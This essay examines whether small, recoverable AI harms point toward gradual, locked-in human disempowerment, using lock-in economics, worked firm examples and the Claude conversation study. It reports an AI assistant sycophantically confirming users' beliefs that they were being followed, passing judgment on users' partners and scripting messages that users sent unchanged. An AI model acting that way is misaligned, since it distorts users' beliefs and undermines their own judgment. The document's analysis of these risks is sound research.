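# Whether Local, Recoverable AI Harms Reveal Civilizational Lock-in

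## The argument and the terms it uses

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humanity could permanently lose influence over its economy, culture and governments step by step, as people hand more of their work and decisions to artificial intelligence (AI), without any AI system seizing power. Nobody has observed such a loss, but researchers have observed many ordinary cases of people handing work and decisions to AI. Some of these cases go wrong, mostly for one person or organization at a time and mostly in ways that people can fix. Writers on AI risk disagree about what these small harms reveal about the possibility of a permanent loss of influence.

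*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, and found that some users had stopped writing their own romantic messages. Over 50 to 100 or more exchanges in a conversation, these users asked what to say next, and Claude supplied the exact wording, emojis and timing, including advice to wait three or four hours before replying. The users appeared to send the texts with little or no change and came straight back for the next one. Some users in the data sent AI-drafted messages, regretted it, and wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me".

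Someone who lets a machine write a dating message and regrets it can apologize and write the next one unaided, so the case does not obviously show anything about humanity's long-run influence. But people in offices and parliaments also let machines speak for them. The question is whether the dating case has anything else in common with a much larger loss of influence.

### Terms

*Delegation* means letting an AI system make a decision or do a task that a person would otherwise do. *Dependence* means that doing without the system has become difficult or impossible. A user who asks for a script to save ten minutes is delegating, and becomes dependent if they can no longer answer a text without one. Dependence is not always harmful. Sharma and colleagues do not count it as disempowering when a person who acquires GPS loses the ability to navigate by the stars, because the person still sees the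 world accurately and acts on their own values.

*Field evidence* means observations of AI systems in actual use, as opposed to laboratory tests, models or scenarios. The Claude conversations are field evidence, but a transcript shows what a user typed and seldom what the user did afterward. The study therefore mostly measured the potential for harm, and could confirm actual harm only where users came back and described it.

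A *local harm* stays with particular people, organizations or places and leaves the wider society able to respond. A *recoverable harm* is one after which the affected people or institutions can regain what they lost without more hardship than they can bear. A harm can be local without being recoverable. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. A hospital can switch off such a tool and go back to its earlier practice, but a patient whose infection went unnoticed may never recover, even though the harm is confined to one person.

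*Structural catastrophe* means a permanent, society-wide loss of human influence caused by the way institutions and incentives interact, not by one event. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines a surviving humanity as permanently disempowered when people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilization and have no realistic way to restore it. The second condition is close to what economists and historians call lock-in, where earlier choices have put the alternatives practically out of reach. People could remain numerous and prosperous while both conditions held. The paper adds that judging whether such a loss has occurred depends partly on values, since someone has to decide which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

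An example that Sharma and colleagues use for another purpose shows how far a local harm is from a structural catastrophe. A resident who cares about a forest but is short of time asks an AI to draft a public comment on a plan to clear it, and the comment misstates the resident's view. That harm is local, and a second letter may repair it. The episode would be part of a structural catastrophe only if public comments had stopped influencing such decisions anywhere in the society and residents had no way to restore that influence.

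### The hypothesis

The hypothesis takes its name from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which considers the economy, culture and states. It argues that these systems serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because the systems cannot run without human work and thought, a dependence that produces what the paper calls implicit alignment. As AI replaces that work and thought, both deliberate control and implicit alignment weaken. Competition drives the replacement, since a firm or government that keeps slower and costlier humans in its key roles loses ground to one that does not. Trouble in one system then spreads to the others, because economic power shapes politics and culture, and cultural shifts alter the economy and politics in turn. *Position* (2025), the version published at a machine-learning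 conference, describes the result as an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence. No AI has to deceive anyone or grab power for this to happen, and each AI may be doing roughly what its operator asked.

### The argument in six steps

Anyone who takes this hypothesis seriously has to explain why the record so far looks so undramatic. One explanation is that the record is a poor guide, and a flattering one:

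1. The dependence on AI that researchers have observed is mild.
2. People can reverse it.
3. People can still compete with AI systems for most work and most positions of responsibility, and this limits how far dependence can go.
4. A structural catastrophe needs conditions that do not yet hold: far more capable AI systems, in use almost everywhere, with effects that feed back through the whole economy.
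5. Field observations, all of them made before those conditions hold, therefore understate the risk.
6. They may also mislead about its shape: where the harm would appear, in what order and how fast.

The claim that the harms are mild concerns what share of AI use goes badly and how badly it goes. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorting a user's picture of reality in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and this was the most common severe problem they measured. With hundreds of millions of people using AI assistants every week, such a rate still means a large number of people. Even *Human Empowerment in an AI Society*, an essay that describes a trend toward disempowerment, concedes that "perhaps it isn't that bad yet, not in most places at least".

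In the second step, reversal covers both the individual who goes back to writing their own messages and the hospital that drops a faulty tool. The third step gives a reason why reversal has been possible. Employers who dislike what an AI system produces can still hire people, and governments still need citizens to pay taxes and staff armies. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a coauthor of the disempowerment paper, made the second point to the interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." In the argument, human competitiveness therefore keeps an alternative to the machine available and gives people bargaining power over institutions that might otherwise neglect them.

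In the fourth step, the conditions work together. A highly capable system would displace few people if few organizations used it, and a weak system would leave the important decisions with humans even if it were used everywhere. Feedback would turn many separate displacements into one process. Firms that needed fewer workers would gain money and political influence, use both to shape the rules, and then need even fewer workers under the new rules. Jedlička (2026) contests whether the feedback would run only in that direction, objecting in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios leave out the social opposition that would push back.

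The fifth step follows from the first four only if the conditions in the fourth step have a real chance of arriving, a premise that writers often leave unstated. If those conditions never arrive, the record of mild harm is accurate, but if they do, projecting today's rates of harm forward would give too low a figure, because all the data would come from a period when people could still stop using the AI.

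The sixth step is that early evidence may point in the wrong direction. For anyone who hopes to learn from field evidence, this is a harder problem than a measurement known to be too low, which an analyst can try to scale up. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a path on which wages rise for a time as AI spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. An economist watching wages during the rise would correctly report good news but learn nothing about the fall. Duvenaud likewise expects the short run to look very good for the average person, with cheaper and better services of almost every kind. In his account, the frightening phase comes after the machine economy has doubled in size many times and humans must compete with it for something basic, such as land or energy.

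For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could examine only single conversations, but the loss that the hypothesis describes would show up in relations between large institutions and the public, for instance in how much a treasury relies on income from human work. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that researchers lack reference points for measuring influence at that level. Every economy and state on record has needed people, so nobody has a baseline for one that does not.

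### Three readings of the same record

*Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, a post by a coauthor of the disempowerment paper, takes the view that present harms might be the first stage of lock-in. It collects what it calls "obvious warning signs". Albania has appointed an AI system named Diella as a government minister, apparently hoping to reduce corruption by slowly giving it more of the state's purchasing. Sweden's prime minister has drawn criticism for asking ChatGPT for second opinions, and British members of parliament use it to write speeches. The post also cites about $100 million of AI-industry money going into lobbying as a case of economic power already turning into political power, with humans doing the work for their own local reasons. None of these episodes is a catastrophe, and people could undo each of them. The author worries that the public will get used to each one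 quickly, so that "the many incremental shifts will obscure just how fundamentally things are changing".

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the disempowerment paper, suggest how personal and societal disempowerment might connect. Before people compete with independent AI systems, they will probably compete with other people who use AI. If those human-AI teams outperform unaided workers but their output reflects the human members' values less faithfully, a growing share of economically and culturally important work would drift away from what people care about, even if all of it were still credited to people. This mechanism is a conjecture that their data do not test. They also distinguish the societal scenario from what they observed, calling it a "more permanent, structural, and pervasive form of disempowerment" than anything in their transcripts.

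Another view is that the harms recorded so far are weak evidence either way. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, comes closest to this view. In its scenario, the first companies and politicians to adopt AI do not feel disempowered. They succeed, their rivals copy them, and signs of drift appear only later, if at all. The early years of a disaster would then look much like those of an ordinary, beneficial technology, and an observer at the time could not tell the two apart by counting harms. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely such scenarios are. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a related difficulty for armed forces, where small losses of human control might go undetected until commanders have already ceded their authority. It proposes long-term studies and statistical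 forecasting to detect the decline earlier.

Narayanan and Kapoor draw a reassuring conclusion, yet they could accept much of the six-step argument. They regard the effects of AI to date as modest. In a survey they cite, 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but that use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. These figures are more than two years old, but the argument does not depend on them. They also hold that institutions correct failures, and give the example of the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. New curbs on trading followed, such as circuit breakers that halt it when prices move too sharply. Finally, they think people remain competitive. In their account, as machines take over a task, its price falls, people move to tasks that machines do not yet do, and a growing share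 of human work consists of controlling AI.

So both sides can assert that dependence is mild, reversible and bounded by what people can still do. In the six-step argument, these conditions are temporary, which is the reason to distrust the record. Narayanan and Kapoor think they result from lasting features of how organizations and economies adopt technology. They argue that organizations do not give a system consequential decisions until it has performed reliably in lesser ones, so a system that misbehaves gets caught while the stakes are low. They also argue that adoption across an economy takes decades, which leaves time to respond. They expect serious systemic damage, including job losses, concentrated power and democratic backsliding, but judge it unlikely to be existential. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan answers the question of how well prepared society is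 for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track."

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the original paper, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It argues that much of the work can be done later, because a danger that unfolds gradually gives people time to understand it, and they could use powerful AI to help them respond. If everyone stood to lose all influence, everyone would also have a very strong incentive to prevent it. The notes offer less reassurance about a similar outcome in which most people lose influence but a small group of owners and officials keeps it.

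The disagreement therefore depends on what makes recovery possible. If it is mainly institutions that learn, such as regulators and courts, each successful correction is some evidence that the next will succeed too, including at higher stakes. If it is mainly that people can still do the work themselves, a long run of recoveries is evidence only about the period in which they keep that ability. The alarmed side must also argue that more capable AI will remove this ability before institutions adapt. The reassured side must argue that institutions and people will keep up with the corrections needed as they go from delegating love letters to delegating the work of ministries.

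## When a harm is recoverable and when a society is locked in

A clerk who has let an AI system check invoices for a month can go back to checking them by hand tomorrow. A company that has done the same for ten years, and has dismissed everyone who knew how to check them, can also go back, but it must first hire and train people. By then, its suppliers may send invoices in a format that only machines read. Most people would call both arrangements reversible, but they differ in who has to act to reverse them, how much that costs and how long it takes.

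Path dependence, lock-in and permanence are easy to confuse, and path dependence is the weakest of the three. Puffert's *Path Dependence* defines it as the dependence of economic outcomes on earlier outcomes and not simply on current conditions. Almost everything in a society has this property. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, observe that people inherit machines, languages, laws, skills and grudges. Lock-in also puts the alternatives out of reach, even for people who would prefer them. Permanence further requires that no realistic way back will ever open. Lock-in need not be permanent, since a country could stay locked into an arrangement for sixty years and then leave it.

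Nobody can observe permanence directly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a failure to recover by some date does not prove a loss is permanent, and that anyone who claims permanence has to explain why recovery would remain impossible. The economic historian Paul David, who did much to make path dependence a topic in economics, calls it an idealization to picture history as passing one fork and then staying locked in (*At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, 1999). Real technologies and institutions meet frequent shocks from politics, culture and the physical environment, and a shock can reopen a settled choice. That counts against confident predictions of permanent disempowerment, but less so if people have lost the means to use such an opening.

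For any particular harm, it helps to ask who can recover from it, what recovery would require and how soon it could happen. The sender of a regretted dating message can recover alone and within days, but for the faulty sepsis tool, the answers differ between the hospital and its patients.

### How reversible steps add up

Suppose a town hall lets an AI system draft its housing decisions. In the first year, officials check every draft and could take the work back the next day. In the third year, the town stops training new staff to write these decisions. In the fifth, it merges its files with those of neighboring towns, in a format built for the system. In the eighth, the last official who used to write the decisions retires. The town could have reversed each step fairly easily at the time. By the ninth year, reversing the first step means reversing the others too, and separating the files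 requires the neighbors' consent.

Adding up what each reversal would have cost at the time is therefore the wrong way to judge the whole sequence. Puffert lists three conditions, drawn from David's work in the 1980s, that raise the later cost. The first is that the parts of a system have to fit one another, so nobody can replace them one at a time. The second is that users gain from using what others use. The third is that people have put money or training into things that are worth little elsewhere. The first two make gradual change impractical and rapid change expensive, because many parties must move together.

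People could lose influence over institutions by the same route. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes people and organizations handing decisions to AI systems, each time for good reasons, while the combined effect weakens the institutions through which people contest decisions and revise objectives. People might keep formal authority after losing effective influence. This would be especially hard to reverse if AI systems took over auditing, appeals and planning, since people use these to notice and undo mistakes.

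### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how choices that suit each chooser can trap all of them. In the model of Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, two technologies compete for adopters who arrive one after another. An adopter's payoff from a technology is its own value plus a gain for each adopter:

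payoff = own value + (gain per adopter × number of adopters)

The gain may come from experience that improves the technology, or from the convenience of using what everyone else uses. Arthur (1983) models this process in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the working paper that preceded the article. Half the adopters prefer one technology, half prefer the other, and they choose in random order. At first each picks their favorite, so the gap between the two technologies changes at random. Eventually the gap grows so wide that the leader becomes the better choice even for those who initially preferred the other. From then on everyone picks the leader, and its lead keeps growing.

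When a technology's benefits grow as more people adopt it, even an economist who knew every preference and cost could not predict which of two technologies would win, and the winner might be the worse one. Hydroelectric power, by contrast, becomes more expensive as builders use up the good dam sites, so it tends to end up sharing the market with other sources in a predictable way, and the effects of small early accidents don't last. Arthur also allows that two technologies can coexist if the gains from adoption level off. Whether AI-led work would lock in therefore depends partly on how much each organization gains when others adopt it too, and on whether that gain keeps growing.

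### An example with 100 firms

In this example, 100 firms can each run a process, such as hiring or purchasing, under the direction of either humans or an AI system. The numbers are invented and follow a payoff table that Puffert adapts from Arthur. The human-led process is worth 10 to a firm and the AI-led one is worth 8, plus 0.1 for every firm using the same process, including itself. In Arthur's version, adopters choose once and never gain from later adopters. Here, firms can reconsider, and all users gain from later adopters. Liebowitz and Margolis think the latter assumption best fits many supposed cases of path dependence.

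Without outside intervention, every firm would choose the human-led process. But suppose the seller of the AI system offers the first 21 buyers a discount worth 3. They take it, and the discount ends. The 22nd firm would get 8 plus 2.2, or 10.2, from the AI-led process and 10 plus 0.1, or 10.1, from the human-led one, so it picks the AI-led process without a discount. The tipping point is a lead of 20 adopters, because 20 times 0.1 makes up the difference of 2 in the processes' own value. Every later firm faces a wider gap and makes the same choice. Arthur thinks that most real cases are like this, in that a technology suits the conditions in which people first adopt it and stays in use after those conditions have changed.

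Once all 100 firms use the AI-led process, each gets 18. If they all returned to the human-led process together, each would get 20. But the first firm to return would get about 10, since it would have nobody to share the human-led process with. The table shows the choice facing the next firm as others leave the AI-led process.

| Firms that have already left | Payoff to the next firm if it stays | Payoff if it leaves |
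|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.0 | 10.1 |
| 20 | 16.0 | 12.1 |
| 40 | 14.0 | 14.1 |
| 60 | 12.0 | 16.1 |
| 99 | 8.1 | 20.0 |

The firms can therefore reverse the change only by acting together, though they don't all have to agree to it. Once 40 firms have left, the 41st does better by following them, and so does every firm after it. But the early leavers have to accept much less than 18 until the rest follow.

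Someone outside the group could pay them to do it, but a small payment wouldn't work. A subsidy of 5 would bring the first leaver to 15.1, still short of 18, so no firm would leave. A subsidy of 8 would bring it to 18.1, and the whole group would leave. Arthur describes the same problem for governments that try to keep road and rail in balance. Small subsidies don't revive the mode that has fallen behind, while large ones drive out the other.

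The subsidy needed to reverse the shift also depends heavily on when it is offered. Just after the discount ended, with 21 firms on the AI-led process and none on the human-led one, a subsidy of 0.2 to each of the next two firms would have sent all the later ones to the human-led process. By the end, it takes a subsidy of about 8 to move even one firm. Over the same period, each AI-using firm's payoff rises from about 10 to 18. An observer who surveyed these firms every year would find growing satisfaction and no harm, even as the shift became harder to reverse.

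The example supports the suspicion that field evidence can mislead, but only under its assumptions. If each process stopped gaining from further adoption after its first 15 adopters, the AI-led one could not make up the difference of 2, and firms would return to the human-led process as soon as the discount ended. The example also assumes that firms never talk to one another. A trade association, union or regulator that could get 41 firms to switch at the same time would provide the kind of opposition that Jedlička finds missing from gradual-disempowerment scenarios.

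### Is harmful lock-in rare?

Liebowitz and Margolis made this objection to Arthur in more detail in 1995. They accept that early choices have lasting effects but deny that this usually means anything has gone wrong. An early choice may bind people without harming them, as when a child happens to part their hair on the left and keeps doing so for life. Or it may turn out badly when nobody could have known better at the time, which is regrettable but not a market failure. They see a market failure only when someone knew, or could have known, of a better course that people could feasibly have taken but did not. They call this third-degree path dependence and argue that it requires an unlikely combination of circumstances.

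Their reason is that a known inefficiency is a chance to make money. If 100 firms would each gain 2 by moving together, whoever organizes the move could take a share of the total gain of 200. A company that owned the human-led process could charge the first 41 firms less than it cost to serve them and recover the loss from the others afterward. Firms could also sign contracts to move on condition that enough others did. Liebowitz and Margolis describe landowners doing something similar where a location becomes more valuable as more businesses settle there. The owner gives the first arrivals cheap leases and recovers the money through higher rents from later ones.

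The famous examples of lock-in have also held up poorly. David argued that typists remain stuck with an inferior keyboard layout, QWERTY, because everyone else learned it. Liebowitz and Margolis found that the experiments favoring the rival Dvorak layout were dubious, and cited ergonomic studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most. Puffert, who is on David's side in the wider dispute, estimates the advantage at nearer 10 percent but concedes that switching would cost more than it is worth. Sony's Betamax had the American video recorder market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS machines arrived in the summer of 1977 and outsold it within months because they offered longer recording times, which customers preferred.

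David replied that the reasoning is circular. To argue that someone would have undone a trap for profit, he wrote, is to rule out market failure altogether by assuming that markets would correct any failure. Given everything that has already happened, what is profitable for a single firm can differ from what would be profitable for all of them. He also asked why only those who doubt that markets end up near the best outcome should bear the burden of proof, when their critics had not measured how far markets are from it either.

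British coal wagons provide better evidence of lock-in than keyboards. Into the middle of the twentieth century, British railways hauled coal in small, antiquated wagons, most of them owned by the mines. Regulation obliged the railways to carry these wagons at set rates or compensate their owners, and larger wagons would have saved little until most of the old ones had gone. Puffert reports research that put the possible saving at about 56 percent of railway operating costs and the social return on the investment at about 24 percent a year. Another historian had defended the small wagons as convenient for customers who wanted small deliveries, but later evidence suggested that few customers benefited. Everyone involved could see the better arrangement for decades, but property rights were too scattered for any entrepreneur to buy out the owners and bring it about. The lock-in ended and the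 wagons were replaced only after the state changed the ownership by nationalizing both the railways and the mines.

This dispute bears on AI in a way its participants did not intend. Liebowitz and Margolis ask whether markets make mistakes that someone could profitably correct, and they count an outcome as efficient if correcting it would cost more than it would bring. Whether humanity could permanently lose its influence is a different question, and there such an outcome is the worst case. The evidence that correctable mistakes are rare is therefore little help in estimating how often people end up in situations they regret but would lose too much by leaving.

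Their remedies also require that someone can own the better alternative and charge for it. That is plausible for software and land, but much less so for a public's influence over its government, which nobody can buy cheaply and resell after the recovery. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) find that claims of inferior lock-in lack empirical support, but they limit this finding to private markets and add that less is known elsewhere. Two of the three systems in the disempowerment hypothesis, culture and the state, lie largely outside private markets.

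### Arthur's model with loss of skill

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) adapts Arthur's model to people deciding how carefully to check an AI system's output. Users range from those who accept a conclusion only after working through the reasons themselves to those who accept the output unless an error is obvious. Careless use saves the user effort, but everyone shares the harm from the errors that slip through. Hila treats this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, although everyone would do better if no one acted selfishly.

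Hila's equation for a user's payoff is

U(n) = P(n)/C + r·n

where n is the number of people who delegate, P is the quality of the result, C is the effort it takes and r is Arthur's gain per adopter. Dividing quality by effort explains why people start. A report of quality 6 that takes two hours scores 3 per hour, and a report of quality 10 that takes ten hours scores only 1. The departure from Arthur is that P depends on n. Quality may rise with adoption at first, but beyond some threshold it falls, for two reasons: errors that nobody checked spread into other people's work, and people lose the ability to judge what they receive. Researchers have begun to measure such loss of skill in AI users, but Hila's paper is purely theoretical and estimates neither the threshold nor the rate of decline.

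In the example of the 100 firms, P could fall until the AI-led process was nearly worthless in itself, and each firm would still have reason to stay because the others did. With effort fixed at 1, a firm on the AI-led process gets P plus 10 when everyone uses it, and the first firm to leave gets 10.1. No firm would leave alone until P had dropped from 8 to below 0.1.

In Hila's equation, the loss of skill lowers the quality of delegated work. It would presumably also lower the value of the human-led alternative. Suppose that after years without practice the human-led process is worth 6 to a firm instead of 10, while the AI-led one is still worth 8. If all the firms left together now, each would get 16, which is less than the 18 it already has, so even a joint exit would leave them worse off. Whether this is permanent depends on retraining. If three years of practice would restore the old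 value, the firms would lose 2 a year for three years and earn it back in the next three. Recovery would be expensive but possible, provided somebody is left who can teach.

Recovery is harder to maintain in Hila's prisoner's dilemma than in the case of the 100 firms. Once all the firms have returned to the human-led process, each gets 20, and a firm that went back to the AI-led one would get about 8, so nobody has to enforce the new arrangement. In a prisoner's dilemma, every user can gain by quietly skipping the checks again, so somebody has to keep enforcing the rule. Hila therefore looks to institutions, which can use audits, disclosure rules and requirements to document where a result came from, and to groups of colleagues who agree on standards and hold each other to them. Hila also considers a mixed outcome likely, in which a stubborn minority of careful users keeps the rest from abandoning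 checks entirely. Even the locked-in state may be only temporarily stable, since undetected errors could pile up until people abandon it.

### Three hard cases

Because of GPS, most sailors can no longer find their position by the stars. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as disempowerment, and in most respects the loss is easy to recover from. Sextants and manuals still exist, and a motivated sailor can learn from them. The US Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation from its required training and brought it back in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy might disable GPS. But recovery depends on the time available. A crew that loses its signal in mid-ocean cannot learn in one night a skill that a navy can restore over several years. If many ships lost the signal at once, most of their crews would lack the skill when they needed it, even though they could in principle relearn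 it.

Railway gauge, the distance between the two rails, is a clearer case of lock-in. More than half of the world's railway routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, which goes back to horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle in England. According to Puffert, many engineers would choose a broader gauge if they could start over, but they don't think the gain would justify the cost of converting. So an arrangement can stay locked in for two centuries and do little damage.

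Differences between gauges did more harm, and people's success in removing them depended on when they noticed the problem. North America had six gauges in wide use by the 1870s and adopted a common standard fairly quickly once long-distance traffic grew. Spain kept its own gauge as its network expanded, and by the time integration with the rest of Europe made the difference expensive, conversion would have cost an estimated $5 billion. In Puffert's account, costly differences survived where networks had grown large before anyone saw the value of a common gauge. The early builders could have changed gauge cheaply, but they had no reason to, because they were mostly serving local needs and could not foresee that value.

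The Dutch childcare benefits affair is the hardest of the three to classify. Over more than a decade, until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, often because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. It demanded that they repay whole years of benefit, in many cases tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 an algorithm scored applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that lacking Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score, and that the officials received no explanation of why the system had picked a case. The rule that a family should lose the entire benefit over a small error came from the authorities' reading of the law, not from the algorithm, and the highest administrative court upheld that reading until October 2019.

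The harm was local, and for the Dutch state it was recoverable. The state stopped using the algorithm, and the court reversed itself. A parliamentary committee described an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The state canceled debts and promised at least 30,000 euros to each parent it recognized as a victim.

The parents, by contrast, could not start the recovery themselves, since they had appealed and lost. Many families waited years for a settlement, and while repayment could cover a debt, it could not give back a home, a career or a marriage that had broken up under the strain. The authorities also took more than a thousand children of affected parents into care. How many of these placements the affair caused remains disputed, but where it did cause them, no payment can restore the years apart. If recovery means regaining what one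 has lost without unbearable hardship, some families recovered, and for others the harm was permanent.

Institutions therefore caught and corrected the error, but the harm to many of the people was not corrected. While the affair lasted, the parents were in a small version of lock-in, because they had no other authority to turn to and no practical way to refuse the debt. The country was not locked in, because people outside the tax authority could still read the files, understand what had gone wrong and force a change. The national ombudsman criticized the tax authority in 2017, and journalists and members of parliament kept pressing for documents until the government had to answer.

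## How much dependence has been measured

Researchers cannot yet measure how far a whole society depends on AI. Instead, they have rated people's conversations with a chatbot, tested people on fraction problems after a chatbot's help had ended, and counted how often doctors find bowel growths without the software they had been using. Claims that present dependence is mild rely on results like these.

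### What the Claude study counted

Sharma and colleagues studied how often a conversation might cause what they call situational disempowerment, rather than dependence as such. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about the world are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. The standard is relative to the person's circumstances, so prisoners who understand their position and act on their own values count as empowered, although they have very little freedom.

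Each of the three conditions has its own kind of distortion. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might mislead them about how well they would suit other work, which is reality distortion. They might start to value job titles and pay above the creative fulfillment they actually want, which is value judgment distortion. Or Claude might draft a cover letter that stresses qualifications they are unsure of, and they might send it as written, which is action distortion.

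In the real conversations, reality distortion came more often from Claude agreeing too readily than from Claude inventing facts, which was rare. For instance, Claude confirmed users' theories that relatives or intelligence agencies were following them. Value judgment distortion typically came from Claude judging someone's character, such as calling a user's partner toxic or narcissistic. Action distortion came mostly from Claude writing complete scripts, like the dating messages.

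The team drew its 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model first discarded those that seemed irrelevant, such as routine coding help, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. It also rated four conditions that might make distortion more likely: the user's vulnerability, emotional attachment to the AI, treatment of it as an authority, and reliance on it. The distortion ratings describe potential rather than confirmed harm. The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary.

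| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |

The reassuring figure of fewer than 1 in 1,000 covers only severe distortion. Moderate action distortion, in which a user regularly hands over significant decisions, is about nine times as common. Reliance comes closest to dependence in the ordinary sense. A severe reliance rating means the user seems unable to get through the day without the AI, like those who asked it whether to shower or eat first. A moderate rating means the user has trouble functioning without it and becomes distressed when it is unavailable.

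These rates are approximate, and the study presents its results as a broad picture rather than precise estimates. To check the ratings, a person labeled 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus matched that person's rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is good agreement for a subjective judgment, but it does not establish how common a rare problem is. Opus found severe reality distortion in about 1,140 conversations, or roughly 1 in 100 of those that passed the first filter. If Opus wrongly rated conversations severe at that same rate, false alarms could account for all of these cases, and a check of 50 conversations would probably miss an error that rare. The filter also missed some cases, removing about 12% of the conversations in a separate test that the full rating would have marked as moderate or severe on at least one scale.

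A larger problem is that the study excludes some dependence by design. Software development accounts for about 40% of the conversations, and under 1% of these show moderate or severe potential for distortion. A programmer who can no longer write a simple program unaided depends on AI, but unless they mention it, their conversation looks like routine coding help and the filter would discard it. The study also does not count a lost skill as disempowering in itself, as the GPS example showed. That is reasonable for a study of personal autonomy, but it means the low rates are weak evidence of how well people could do their jobs if the AI stopped working.

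### From conversations to people

Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot that holds 100 million conversations a day. They consider this a cautious figure, since ChatGPT alone had over 800 million weekly users in October 2025. At the measured rates, about 76,000 conversations a day would have severe potential for reality distortion, and 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user. By the same arithmetic, about 40,000 a day would show severe reliance. The calculation applies rates from Claude to a much larger service, and the researchers expect rates to vary substantially between assistants, because they behave differently and attract different people.

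It also counts conversations rather than people, which matters a great deal for judging dependence. Suppose everyone has one conversation a day, each with the same 1 in 1,300 chance of severe potential for reality distortion. Over a year, about a quarter of users would have at least one such conversation, but hardly any would have several, and those affected could easily recover. Now suppose that 1 user in 1,300 has such a conversation every day and the others never do. Very few people would be in trouble, but they would be in it all the time. The weekly rate would be the same in both cases, so we can't distinguish them by looking at single conversations.

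The difference matters because distortions may build on one another. Someone who acts on a false belief has to make the next decision in circumstances that the belief helped create. Sharma and colleagues compare this to people who lose themselves in a relationship for decades. They have no data on this buildup, but they found that the potential for reality distortion usually grew over the course of a single conversation, while the potential for the other two kinds of distortion mostly held steady.

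Signs of actual harm to users were rarer than signs of potential harm. The raters found markers of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100) and of actual action distortion in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600). These are probably underestimates, since they depend on users reporting the harm. Many users who had sent Claude's words to a partner or relative regretted it at once. But most of those who had adopted a false belief kept believing it, even after they had ended relationships or lost money over it, so they saw no reason to try to recover, although they still could.

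### A rising trend and satisfied users

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the team looked for a trend in conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The sample included more than 560,000 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

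The rise has several possible explanations. People may have brought more personal problems to Claude, and the share of conversations on high-risk subjects grew. But the rates also rose within those subjects, so a change of topic cannot explain the whole increase. Users may also have become more willing to reveal that they were struggling. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rates rose over months rather than in a single jump.

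The trend could also arise without any change in how people use Claude. Suppose that out of 100 rated conversations, 4 are disempowering and 30 are complaints about faulty answers. If a better model removes 20 of the complaints, the disempowering conversations rise from 4% to 5% of the total. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility, and their figures fit it. The share of ratings that were thumbs down fell from about 24% to 16% between October 2024 and October 2025. The trend is therefore weak evidence that dependence is growing, though it also doesn't support the view that the problem is fading as models improve.

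Users gave more approval than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, for all three kinds of distortion. Approval fell below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and shown regret, but stayed above average when they had adopted false beliefs. Approval is therefore a poor warning signal, as was the growing satisfaction of the invented firms that were becoming locked into an AI-led process.

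This could matter for how future assistants behave, because developers often train them with a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will rate highly. The team tested one on 360 artificial conversations designed to tempt an assistant into taking over the user's judgment. For each, they generated 32 answers and looked at which ones the preference model scored highest. Choosing answers by score did not much change the share of disempowering ones. Judging by this test, training on such scores would neither strengthen nor correct assistants' tendency to foster dependence.

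### Fractions and reading passages

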